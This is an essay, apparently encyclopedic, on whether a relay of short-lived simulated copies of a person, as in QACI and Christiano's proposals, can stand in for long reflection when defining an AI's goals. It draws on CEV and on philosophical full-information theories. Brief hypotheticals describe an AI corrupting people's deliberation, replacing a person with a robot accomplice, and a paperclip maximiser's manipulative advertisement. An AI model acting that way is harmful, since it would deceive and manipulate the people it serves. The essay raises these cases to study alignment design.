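# Whether conclusions reached by a relay of copies count as one person's reflective endorsement

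## What a relay of copies is and why it is proposed

A relay of copies is a proposed method for working out what a person would value after far more reflection than a human life allows. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Many simulated copies of the person each think for a short time, instead of one simulated person thinking for a very long time. Each copy reads the notes of the one before and leaves notes for the next.

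Suppose a woman has to decide how much weight animal suffering deserves, and someone can simulate her mind in full. She starts with the common view that a pig's pain matters but matters less than a child's, though she can't say how much less. One simulation of her could think about the question for ten years. It would read philosophy and zoology, change its mind a few times, forget a good deal, and reach an answer as a person ten years older. Or the same ten years of work could be divided among 3,650 simulations, each working for one day. Each would start with her mind as it is this morning, open a file, work on it until night, and leave it for the next simulation.

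The actual woman is the *original*. Each one-day simulation is a *fresh copy*, which starts from the same saved state as the others and has no memory of them. A copy's day is an *episode*. The notes, arguments and tools it leaves behind are the *record*, and a *handoff* passes the record from a copy that stops to one that starts. A *relay* is a sequence of episodes joined only by handoffs. In *continuous reflection*, the ten-year version, one simulated person deliberates for the whole period and keeps her memories and changes of character.

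### Telling an AI how to find the values

Nobody knows how to write human values down in a form that a machine could follow. One way around this is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*. *Superintelligence 14*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains it as specifying a way to specify what we value, which leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* applies the idea to a utility function U, a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is. It defines U(w) as how good a person would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The programmer describes the person and the process, and doesn't have to enter a figure for, say, the pain of a pig, because the process determines it. Extrapolated volition, meaning what a person would want if better informed, more thoughtful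 and more mature, is a target of this kind.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define such a target exactly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes the method as making a mathematical model of a single human brain, specifying an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the good, and letting U be the utility function it arrives at. An AI with U as its goal need not run the simulation. The number of primes below some enormous number is easy to define and very hard to compute, but we can still know a fair amount about it. Similarly, an AI might become confident that U assigns torture a low value long before it could tell how U values pigs relative to children.

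Christiano claimed that the proposal gave the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He explained his motive in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the note that announced the proposal. Because catastrophe was a real threat, he thought it sensible to work now on avoiding death and to leave as much philosophy as possible to someone with more time.

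*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every choice about the model in this recipe is also a choice about what bears on ethics. For example, someone must decide whether the simulated brain gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but empathy seems to rest partly on the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, and empathy matters when the question is animal suffering. Someone must also decide how long the simulation runs, and people have much weaker intuitions about that than about right and wrong. A relay still requires these choices, and it also requires choosing which morning the copies wake on, how long an episode lasts, and how large the record may grow.

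### Whether anyone could endure the long version

Christiano's simulated person has to stay sane and on task for centuries. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a reader asked him to imagine being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on one moral question. The reader suggested that he might be mentally ill after ten years and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that this box would contain unlimited computing power, and that its occupant would probably begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with. He conceded that her values might change in other ways. For example, a person who finds infinitely powerful computers around her will realise that her situation is hypothetical, and may then change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

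Some readers found the reply unpersuasive, and they had a point. Building a world from nothing could change the builder, with early choices steering later ones. Unlimited computing power also offers endless ways to put off the work. And the first occupant would have to organise a whole society while guarding her own values, with nobody there yet to help.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took the worry about values further. He wrote that an instruction to do whatever a copy of him would do after ten thousand years of moral thought seems to "positively beg for value drift", which LessWrong's *Value drift* defines as change in the values or goals of a person or an AI system over time, often in ways that nobody intended. It seemed much safer to him to let ten copies of him spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample. He argued that "more thinking"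 covers both solving a given problem and changing one's own values. To place the cases in between, he suggested looking at the length of thought, the nature of the problem and the amount of output.

By those criteria, the animal-suffering relay has little in common with Armstrong's safe example except brevity. Its episodes are even shorter than the week in that example, but its question is an open moral one, as in his dangerous example, where an answer is itself a change in what the person values. The record passed between the copies can also be very large.

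Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on these problems for many years, replied to Armstrong by suggesting that the idealised person could spend her first few years working out how to protect herself against value drift. Dai thought the more urgent problem was that a person thinking alone for even a few years would likely go crazy, so designers must first work out the social life of a group of simulated people. Armstrong doubted that the occupant could fix the set-up from inside. He had met people with plans for long simulations who had never considered value drift, and he expected to fail if he tried to preserve his own values with only the resources inside a simulation. He observed that everyone would immediately see the flaws in a plan to lock safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, yet people worry less when the same plan involves a simulation. He thought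 such a project was possible with thorough planning and the help of psychologists and anthropologists.

Neither of them cites evidence, and there could hardly be any about ten thousand years of thought. Dai's guess seems safe for a few years alone in an empty simulation, but it doesn't follow that a relay is needed. Another participant in that exchange proposed a simulated town of at least thirty people, ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. That company might well keep a person sane. But after ten years there, whatever she concludes about animals will be partly due to her neighbours' influence.

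A relay instead removes the ten years. No copy is alone for more than a day, so none has time to break down, and each starts with the original's character unchanged. Fatigue and resentment cannot build up in any copy. Neither can rigid opinions, which another participant feared more than drift after watching people's values set in youth and never change again. Changes can accumulate only in the record.

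### From repeated days to QACI

Christiano later worked out a scheme much closer to a relay. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person receives a question as a computer file of at most one gigabyte and has a few days to write an answer. Meanwhile, she can put any other question to an oracle, a black box that immediately returns her considered judgment. Her considered judgment on that question is whatever she would have written if she had been given it instead, with the same few days to answer. The definition is deliberately circular. If J is the oracle's answers and R[J] is the answers she gives with the oracle's help, then J reflects her considered judgment when J = R[J], meaning that further reflection of this kind changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may be random.

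The same few days thus repeat with different files. She can do long tasks by storing intermediate results in a question. She advances a calculation by one step, then asks what the result of the advanced calculation is. A relay applies this method to deliberation. *Implementing our considered judgment* also warns about the length of an episode. A four-year-old's considered judgment on political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many times the days repeated, and an adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too. Christiano hoped that an adult with a few days is above the threshold at which repetition helps. Nobody knows whether an adult with one day is above it on a question like the moral standing of pigs.

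Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, is the clearest worked-out relay. It begins with one real day. An AI that can so far do nothing else generates a large file of random text, which Leake calls the question, and sends it to a user at a computer. The user thinks for a day and sends back a file of her own, the answer. The rest of the AI's code starts to run only after that.

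The random text is so unlikely to occur anywhere else that the AI can use it to identify this user on this day. It carries no information about her values. The AI can then consider what she would have answered if the file had contained something different. Leake calls each such substitution a query. The AI may simulate the user's day in detail or make a rougher guess, depending on how much accuracy it needs and how much computation it can do. Because the real day ended before the AI began to act, the AI should have no way to influence the person whose answers define its goal.

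For the woman with the question about animals, the queries run as follows:

1. The AI replaces the random text with a plain question: how much weight does animal suffering deserve? It works out what she would have sent back that night. Say it is six pages of considerations, a reading list and a request to look into fish.
2. Those pages, word for word, become the file that she opens on the same morning in the next query. She has no memory of having written them. She reads, works, and sends back an improved version.
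3. The AI repeats the step, always copying the last answer verbatim into the next question. It does not have to interpret her prose.
4. At the start of each answer the AI looks for one fixed phrase, which declares that she is done. When the phrase appears, the sequence stops, and the AI takes the formal mathematics that follows as the result.

Leake opens with a broader question, which utility function represents human values, but the procedure is the same. The record can also hold more than prose, such as a program that successive copies extend and use to pass on what they know. A copy may ask for a branching arrangement, for example fifty separate sequences on fifty prompts and a further sequence to combine the results. A single copy, who first saw the matter that morning, decides when to stop.

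A later version fixes the size of the random file at one gigabyte. The user, who knows in advance how the whole scheme works, may return a mathematical expression that calls for another run of her day with a new message in the file, so each copy decides whether there will be a next one. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, require the substituted file to have exactly as many bits as the original, since the AI is replacing only those bits. A short question therefore needs padding, and a record can't be longer than the original file.

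One reader objected that the user is supposed to solve an enormously hard problem given unlimited simulated time, yet the procedure regularly wipes her memory and she keeps only the insights she can fit into the file. The reply was that a gigabyte is a lot of text, roughly a billion letters and more with compression, and that the file might link to a wiki on a simulated internet.

A billion letters is ample storage for the ten-year relay but tight for the much longer one. Over 3,650 episodes, it allows about 274,000 letters per copy, or 45,000 words, so every copy could add a short book without deleting anything. Over Armstrong's ten thousand years, there would be 3.65 million episodes, with room for about 274 letters each, or a couple of sentences, so the copies would mostly have to condense and overwrite. These figures leave aside how much of the file a copy can read in a day. That reply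 also doesn't answer the other half of the objection, because a bigger file doesn't help a copy pass on an insight it cannot put into writing.

A longer relay is also more likely to suffer an accident. A critic pointed out that somewhere in millions of repetitions the simulated user will go for a walk and get hit by a truck, or knock a cup onto the keyboard and send gibberish. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per day, the ten-year relay has about a 0.4 percent chance of suffering one, and the ten-thousand-year relay about 97 percent. Leake proposed putting slight variations of each question to a thousand copies and discarding garbled or missing answers. This handles isolated accidents but is less effective against a bad idea that each copy finds persuasive and passes on. Leake's only answer to that problem was that it seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.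 *Implementing our considered judgment* describes the extreme form, which Christiano also thought unlikely, in which an answer leads whoever reads it to give that same answer to every question.

### Whose conclusion, and which one

Leake proposes QACI as a way to extrapolate the user's volition, as though she had far more time to think. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of the research, has a heading for QACI as an implementation of long reflection. According to a comment made on behalf of Orthogonal, the group where Leake and Persson worked out the mathematics, the scheme serves whatever its user is really pursuing. If the people in the interval wanted to maximise diamonds, QACI would maximise diamonds. Nothing outside the copies corrects their values, so it matters a great deal whether the final answer belongs to the original person.

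Suppose the last copy reports that a pig's pain counts for a fifth as much as the same pain in a child. Whose conclusion is that? Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a value after considering it and the reasons for it, and the only person in the relay who has approved this exact figure, with all the reasons now in the file, may be a copy who first read it that morning. Philosophers of personal identity distinguish two relations that can tie such stages together. *Psychological connectedness* is the direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times. *Psychological continuity* is overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which can join a woman of eighty to a girl of six with whom she shares few direct links. Every copy in the relay is only a day away from the original, so its direct links to her are very strong, stronger than the ten-year thinker's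 are by the end, but copy 3,650 remembers nothing that copy 3,649 did.

Whether continuous reflection would have arrived at a fifth is a separate question, since a stranger might come to the same figure without its becoming the woman's own view. There may also be no single figure to match, because her reflection may be *path-dependent*, meaning that where it ends depends on the order and manner in which it proceeds. One simulated decade might then bring her to a half and another, with the same books in a different order, to a tenth. The relay's figure might differ from the figure reached in one of those decades by no more than the two decades' figures differ from each other.

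## What definitions of extrapolated volition ask of the deliberation

The proposals disagree about what conditions the relay's figure of a fifth must meet to count as the woman's own. The best-known is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He tried to specify what a superintelligent AI should do, assuming someone had already found a way to make it do a chosen thing. His answer covers all of humanity, but he develops it from the case of one man, Fred.

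Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. To work out a volition, an AI needs a procedure that takes in knowledge of Fred's brain and of the world and returns what Fred would want. Yudkowsky warned that calling a procedure's output a volition does not make it one. One could imagine a potted plant in Fred's place, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition. A relay of copies is a better candidate than a plant, but one would still have to show that its conclusions are what Fred would want.

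Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" describes humanity's volition, in what he called poetic terms, as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". *Coherent* refers to agreement between different people's extrapolated wishes, so coherence isn't an issue with a single original. The four conditions still apply to her, and a relay meets some of them much better than others.

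### The four conditions

The record can easily meet the *knew more* condition when the missing knowledge is quick to read. One line about box B is enough to correct Fred, and a fresh copy can learn from a page of notes what the last hundred copies found out about fish. But Yudkowsky also imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asked what this Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need new skills, several unfamiliar disciplines, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thought this would take years, even with a crash course that went well. In a relay, every episode begins with the Fred who has not taken the course. The record can include the textbooks, but each copy gains only what he can learn in a day, plus whatever he is willing to take on trust from the record.

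The condition *thought faster* covers a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Seven copies with a day each could probably manage that too, because the better plan is short and anyone who reads it can see that it is better. A moral weight is harder to pass on, since a copy who reads "a fifth" in the file cannot tell from the number alone that it is better than a quarter. Yudkowsky extended the condition to include thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons. A relay adds days of thought but does not change any copy's brain.

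The third condition is harder for a relay to meet. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred's wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. In a relay, though, each copy starts the day with the hatred at full strength. He can read in the record that he will want to kill Steve and that the reason he gives himself will be false. He may well heed that warning, but he will be overruling a feeling that the Fred in Yudkowsky's example has outgrown. Likewise, if the woman wishes she cared less about whether an animal is cute, copy 3,650 will still care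 about it as much as the first did.

A designer could weaken the unwanted feeling in the saved state before any copy wakes. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified themselves, they would see Fred's regret after such a change much as they see his regret about the box. But someone would have to choose the edit, and the copies would no longer start out the same as the original.

The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* raises a further worry about this condition. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours similarly, but would redesign the universe very differently if they had the power. The post argues that our ideas of who we wish we were come mostly from this ideological thinking, which daily life has never tempered. One reply was that the extrapolation should count ideology only as far as it would apply in concrete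 situations the person had lived in. The relay's copies can hardly follow that advice, because even if the woman holds on paper that all suffering counts equally, no copy of her ever has to live by that belief for a month.

On the condition that people have *grown up farther together*, Yudkowsky said that the extrapolation should not produce the person you would become by deciding things "alone in a padded cell". People normally develop among other people, and he wanted to include the social forces that make them nicer. A fresh copy alone with a file and a person who thinks alone for ten years are both in something close to a padded cell, so this part of the condition counts equally against both. If the designer adds companions, the ten-year thinker can make friends with them. If the relay's companions restart every morning along with the copy, nobody gets beyond a first day's acquaintance.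 If they carry on while she restarts, then after ten years they have grown up and she hasn't. They will also have had 3,650 days to learn how to persuade her, while she meets them as strangers each morning.

### Growth, chipping and distance

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to "encapsulate moral growth". He wanted the extrapolation to run far enough to find practices that seem harmless now but would horrify us later. He suggested keeping chimpanzees in cages as one candidate. This aim seems to favour continuous reflection, because the copies don't grow, though his evidence for moral growth is historical. He wrote that moral ideas had improved greatly over a few thousand years and that segregated buses were still within living memory.

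Moral growth of that sort passed from one generation to the next. Nobody alive today took part in the argument over abolishing slavery, and people learned its conclusion from their parents, schools and books. So moral growth does not always need one continuous mind, which is probably the best argument for a relay that Yudkowsky's text supplies. But it may not fully apply to copies. A child has few settled opinions to give up and spends perhaps twenty years among people who take the new view for granted, while a fresh copy starts with an adult's opinions and has only one day.

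Yudkowsky described his own moral thinking as "chipping away at the question, waiting to be struck by a good idea", and said this was the process he meant to extrapolate. A relay is good at chipping away, since each copy can start where the last one stopped and see from the record which lines of argument have already failed. It is worse at waiting for ideas, because an idea that strikes someone on Thursday often began with something they half noticed on Monday, and the relay keeps that only if Monday's copy thought it worth writing down.

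Yudkowsky also proposed three quantities for judging an extrapolation, which he called ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self, and how far the extrapolation went by "firm steps". At short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, the answer would become obvious in hindsight only after long education and argument. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

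In a relay, the two parts of distance can differ, because the conclusion may be easy to explain to the original even if the steps leading to it are not. The last copy is the original plus one day. If she understands and accepts the conclusion, then presumably the original could also come to accept it after a day with the same file, so it can't be very hard to explain. Someone who thought for ten years might easily end up with a view that she could not explain to her younger self in a day. But copy 3,650 may accept a premise because, according to the file, copy 2,114 checked it. The explanation is then short only because it leaves out the reasons for accepting that premise.

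Yudkowsky thought that the more distant our future selves are from us, the less weight we should give their wishes, and that their instructions to do something should lose weight much faster than their objections. If our remote future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, we should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but we should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the end of the essay he no longer wanted this rule fixed in the initial design, but it still seems sensible for a relay with doubtful steps. If the last copy objects to some way of treating pigs, her objection deserves more weight than a plan of hers to rearrange the world for the pigs' benefit.

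### Scoring the person you became

Christiano later dropped the simulated person from his 2012 proposal and preferred to rely on what real people actually conclude. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he had described a policy under which an AI keeps people safe, leaves their options open, lets them deliberate however they want, and acts on their wishes once they have worked them out. In a later comment he looked for a utility function from which that policy would follow. The function could not equate value with whatever people conclude, because the AI would then have a reason to corrupt their deliberation.

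His solution was to have people score each short stretch of their own development. Someone looks at the person she actually became over, say, the next hour, and estimates how much of her value was lost when that person replaced her. A loss of zero means that nothing went wrong, and 100 percent means that nothing she cared about survives. Much later, when people have become wise enough to judge the AI, they give the outcome a final score F. If l₁ to lₙ are the losses, the utility is

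U = F × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ).

Christiano multiplied the numbers because a sum would let many good hours make up for one in which the AI killed the person and put a robot accomplice in her place. In a product, a single factor near zero brings the whole result near zero. Small losses also compound quickly. At 0.1 percent a day, someone would keep less than 3 percent of her value after ten years, so the method works only if ordinary losses are tiny, as he expected. He also thought this way of combining the numbers had many problems.

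In a relay, it is hard to say whom the question is about, because copy 1 stops at night and nobody wakes up as the person she became. If "the person you became" means copy 2 as she wakes, the loss is zero, because both copies started from the same saved state. The loss is also zero at every later handoff, whatever the file contains, so the relay would get a perfect score even if the file drifted from careful argument to crankery over ten years.

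A better reading compares the original with the last copy at the end of that copy's day, after the file has influenced her. That comparison would at least detect crankery. But neither the original nor copy 3,649 became the last copy. The comparison also loses the main attraction of Christiano's method, that each judgement concerned a change small enough for the judge to understand. Here the judge would have to assess ten years of accumulated argument at once, by its effect on a woman who first read it that morning.

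*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, contains a version that suits a relay better. It is based on whom you would delegate to rather than whom you became. From all the people in the possible futures the AI is considering, you pick the one you would most trust to decide. That person picks the next delegate in the same way, and after many rounds the AI chooses the action it predicts the final delegate would like. Your usual choice is yourself in the near future, but you may pick someone else, for instance if you are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely. A delegate doesn't have to remember you. Copy 1 can sensibly ask whether she would trust a fresh copy with this file, and whether she would trust that copy more with a different file.

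The report concedes that small errors at each step could lead the chain astray, but adds that ordinary life carries the same risk because people's daily choices shape who they become. It calls both a "bucket brigade". That is a fair reply to the objection that only the relay depends on handoffs. But the report also expects the delegates to get smarter and grow until they can judge things the first person could not, whereas in a relay only the file improves.

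Approval of every step also has a known weakness, which two of the report's examples illustrate. In one, someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant paperclip maximiser and decides five years later to devote himself to making paperclips. In the other, air of a slightly wrong composition drives people mad too slowly for an observer to notice. A daily check would catch neither. A relay protects against the air, because no copy breathes it for more than a day, but it protects against the advertisement only until some copy describes it persuasively in the record.

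### End states, processes and approval

Definitions of extrapolated volition fall into three kinds. Some specify an end state the person must reach, some specify a process she must go through, and some require the original person's approval. Many proposals combine these requirements.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, mostly describes an end state. The AI should do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The earlier condition that people had grown up together is omitted. If only the end state matters, a relay is an acceptable way to reach it, but no copy does. One copy weighs the arguments about fish and another weighs those about insects, so no copy has weighed both unless reading a summary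 counts. The relay does better on self-knowledge, because 3,650 copies take notes on the same unchanging person. But one person thinking for ten years doesn't reach the end state either, so under this kind of definition both methods are approximations, and the closer one is better. Philosophers' full-information theories, on which a person's good is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, are definitions of the same kind.

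If a definition fixes a process, whether a relay satisfies it depends on that process. Christiano's 2012 proposal calls for continuous reflection, so a relay is a different process. Yudkowsky's 2004 text describes people who grow up as well as gradually work through questions, and a relay only works through questions. QACI makes the relay itself the process, so the relay satisfies the definition automatically. This proves very little, because someone who decodes a potted plant could also define his decoding as the process.

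A process also has to distinguish improvement from mere change. According to Arbital, an AI can't just predict what a civilisation will think in a thousand years, because by then everyone may have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. Arbital accepts changes of moral belief that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A relay avoids lasting bliss fairly well, since no copy can stay in that state past midnight. It is more vulnerable to arguments that merely change minds, which Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* contrasts with valid ones. *Extrapolated volition* gives the extreme example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain of anyone who sees it. Once something like that is in the record, it works on every copy, because each one meets it for the first time.

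A relay has an advantage where a definition requires approval, because each copy is so close to the original that her verdict is good evidence of what the original would say after a day with the same file. Yudkowsky thought approval should be decisive between friends, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, no one should claim to be acting on his deeper wishes.

But he doubted that people in the past should have a veto over the future. He suggested that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have questioned abolition if it led there. If the original person must approve the result after a day's reading, she may block the growth that the extrapolation was supposed to find.

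She could approve the method instead. Yudkowsky's definition adds that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so if a woman understands relays and wants one, that helps make it the right method for her. She has to give that approval as she is now because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, you can't choose a definition of wisdom by asking what you would choose if you were already wiser in that sense. You can start from your present judgement, let a somewhat wiser self revise it, and repeat. The woman's consent this morning is therefore a legitimate start, but a wiser self might withdraw it. The copies can revise the method on paper, but each does so with only this morning's judgement.

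### Defining the target or estimating it

Yudkowsky's text allows the relay to approximate the deliberation that a definition describes, whereas the discussion so far has required it to be that deliberation. When a reader asked how an AI would extrapolate what people would think if they knew more, he said that it would approximate an idealised version of an experiment in which someone put new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and saw what your opinion was after you had grown up for fifty years. He wanted to set up the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of simple fact. He said he described the simulation of individual minds in such detail because he was "defining what I wish to approximate". The AI itself might use a much cruder method.

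Arbital's account of extrapolated volition as a moral theory makes the same separation. For a given person at a given moment, what is right is a fixed logical constant, the result of running the extrapolation on her mind as it then is. Nobody can run it in full, but an approximation still provides information. If a trustworthy and very intelligent AI reports that after some thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether eating them is right.

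A relay can therefore *define* the woman's values or *estimate* them. QACI uses its relay as a definition, so whatever the last copy writes is the target and cannot be wrong. If the relay is an estimate, the target is what she would conclude after ten years of continuous growth, and the relay's output is evidence of that conclusion. If a copy sends back gibberish, a designer who uses the relay as a definition has to accept it unless a correction is built in, while one who uses it as an estimate can discard it as bad evidence.

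An estimate of what someone would endorse has to be accurate, but it doesn't have to come from a single deliberator, just as a pollster can predict how a town will vote without living there. This makes the objection that no copy ever lived with the conclusion much weaker. The ten-year thinker is also a simulation, so her endorsement isn't an act of the original person either. Anyone who would follow her conclusion already accepts what someone *would* endorse as a guide, and an accurate estimate provides that.

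The objection then takes a different form. The copies in the relay are working on how much a pig's pain matters, whereas an estimator would be working on what this woman would think about a pig's pain after ten years. One copy could answer the two questions differently. Suppose she finds an argument for a weight of one half convincing tonight, but knows that she drops most convincing arguments within a month. She should write down one half if she is deliberating, but something closer to her starting figure if she is forecasting. If the copies deliberate, their answer is evidence about what she would think after ten years only to the extent that short episodes and long growth converge on the same answer. Calling the relay an estimate does not show that they do.

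If the copies forecast instead of deliberating, it is less clear why they should be copies of her. None of them has experience of being older than she will be tonight, and an AI that had studied how many people change with age might do better. Christiano noted that one can make calibrated predictions about a person with vastly less computing power than a human brain uses. A critic replied that predicting a person's values usefully requires something that makes value judgements as that person would. If so, the copies do have an advantage, but it is in deliberating, so convergence matters again.

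Testing the estimate is also awkward. The obvious way is to run the ten years, but if the woman could not endure them, an accurate estimate would describe her breakdown, and nobody wants an AI to act on what she would conclude in that state. The estimate therefore has to be of a healthy decade, with company and protection against value drift, and someone has to specify what that means. Specifying it brings back many of the design problems that the relay was supposed to avoid, though perhaps in a milder form, since nobody has to live through the decade.

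More copies won't necessarily make the estimate better. They all start from the same morning with the same mood and opinions, so their errors will tend to be in the same direction and won't average out. It isn't obvious whether the relay would understate or overstate how far ten years would change her. It may understate the change because it can keep only what she will accept in a day. It may overstate the change because an argument can win someone over for a day and seem weak a year later.

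Yudkowsky expected the AI to extrapolate a range of possibilities. For example, it might be 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on some proposition. If spread and muddle were too great, an AI at an early stage should leave the question open or shut down safely rather than guess. A relay returns only one result. If some of the woman's possible decades would end at a tenth and others at a half, a good estimate would include that range and the probability of each part of it. Running several relays with different opening prompts would reveal some of the variation. But they would all begin on the same morning, so even if they agreed on a fifth, her possible decades might still end at very different fractions.

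## Forgetting between experiences in full-information theories of a person's good

In the 1990s, philosophers considered a procedure that closely resembles the relay. They wanted to know how a person could learn what many different lives would be like for her, well enough to say which was best. One suggestion was that she live the lives one at a time and forget each before starting the next. These philosophers were asking what is good for a person, whereas the woman in the relay is asking how much animals matter. But the difficulty is much the same, because the experiences that inform the person judging can also change her.

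### An adviser who knows everything

What a person wants isn't always good for her, since she may be misinformed, like Fred when he asked for box A. But if her good were whatever she would want if she knew everything, looking up film times could never be good for her, because she would already know them. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, uses this example to explain why several philosophers turned the informed self into an adviser.

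Peter Railton published the best-known full-information theory in 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) quotes the passage in which Railton identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) calls the actual person A and the informed one A+. Something is good for A exactly when A+, thinking about A's situation, would want A to want it. For example, A+ doesn't need to look up film times, but she would want A to look them up.

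A designer could ask the last copy in a relay Railton's question, which is what she wants the original to want, rather than what she wants herself. She has lived only a day longer than the original, so her answers to the two questions would probably be nearly the same. The ten-year thinker's answers might differ, because she may have come to love living among rescued pigs and still see that the woman she used to be would hate it.

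Railton's adviser has to be *vividly* informed because a fact sheet leaves out what an option would feel like. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends the requirement by pointing out that a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option at all. Sobel compares the theory to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order, all without any view about which flavour ought to win. Amnesia between lives would serve the same purpose as cleaning the palate.

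### Lives in series and lives with amnesia

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach was unworkable, though he later defended these theories. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, he relied on the claims that someone can evaluate certain lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

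If the first claim is true, written descriptions can't fully inform A+, so she has to live the lives. The simplest way is to live them one after another with her memory intact. But then she can have each kind of first experience only once. Sobel's example was a person's possible first kisses. After several, she can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. Campbell adds the case of a person whose possible lives all include 1963. In the first life, the news of Kennedy's assassination would hit her as it hits someone living through that year, but in later lives she would already remember it.

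Sobel considered amnesia as a way round this. A+ forgets each life before living the next, so that she lives each as though it were the only one, unaffected by those before it. When she has finished, all the memories return so that she can compare the lives. Campbell likens this to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer remembers vividly on waking.

Sobel thought that restoring A+'s memories would cause further problems. Remembering a life is different from living it, and A+ would remember each life as someone who has also lived all the others. A devout life that seemed full of meaning while she lived it might seem merely sheltered when she remembers it. Sobel also thought the process might drive her insane. Requiring that A+ be sane may not solve this because, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out, anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her might go mad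 in this way, and then no suitable adviser exists.

A relay avoids both of these problems because no copy ever gets the others' memories back. But its forgetting has a different purpose, to stop a simulated person from breaking down or drifting, and it separates experiences less thoroughly. Suppose copy 40 spends a day in a simulated slaughterhouse and describes it in the record. If copy 41 reads the description before her own first visit, she knows in advance what upset copy 40. A designer who wants an unprepared reaction has to keep those pages from her until after the visit.

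Two more of Sobel's objections apply to informed advisers in general. One is that a person's outlook changes with age, so she has many possible advisers, who may disagree. In Campbell's example, someone must choose between informing Susan as she was at five, as she was at twenty and as she is at fifty. Picking one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing their views against each other. A relay doesn't have to combine them, because all its copies start from the same morning, but choosing that morning means picking one Susan. If a relay started from Susan at twenty and another from Susan at fifty gave different weights to a pig's pain, we would find no reason in either relay to prefer one weight over the other.

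The other objection is that A+, having known far better lives, might decide that A would be better off dead, much as people sometimes judge life after a severe brain injury by comparing it with what they have lost. A relay is fairly safe from this objection because a copy that has been away from the original's life for one day is unlikely to look down on it.

### Whether the adviser has become someone else

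Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as a religious or a secular one, or one in the arts or in business. She asks how we could compare the loves and hates we would have in each life "as the different persons we would become". She gives two arguments against full-information theories, and both bear on relays.

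The first is that an adviser may have changed too much to have any authority over the person she advises. Kurt Norlin's 1995 review of Rosati's article gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Likewise, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

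A relay has a good answer to this objection, because the tactless woman's copies are as tactless as she is, so she can hardly dismiss their advice as coming from strangers. But their tactlessness also means that none of them can feel what her friends feel, which is what she needed advice about. They can record that the friends are hurt, but she may well have known that already.

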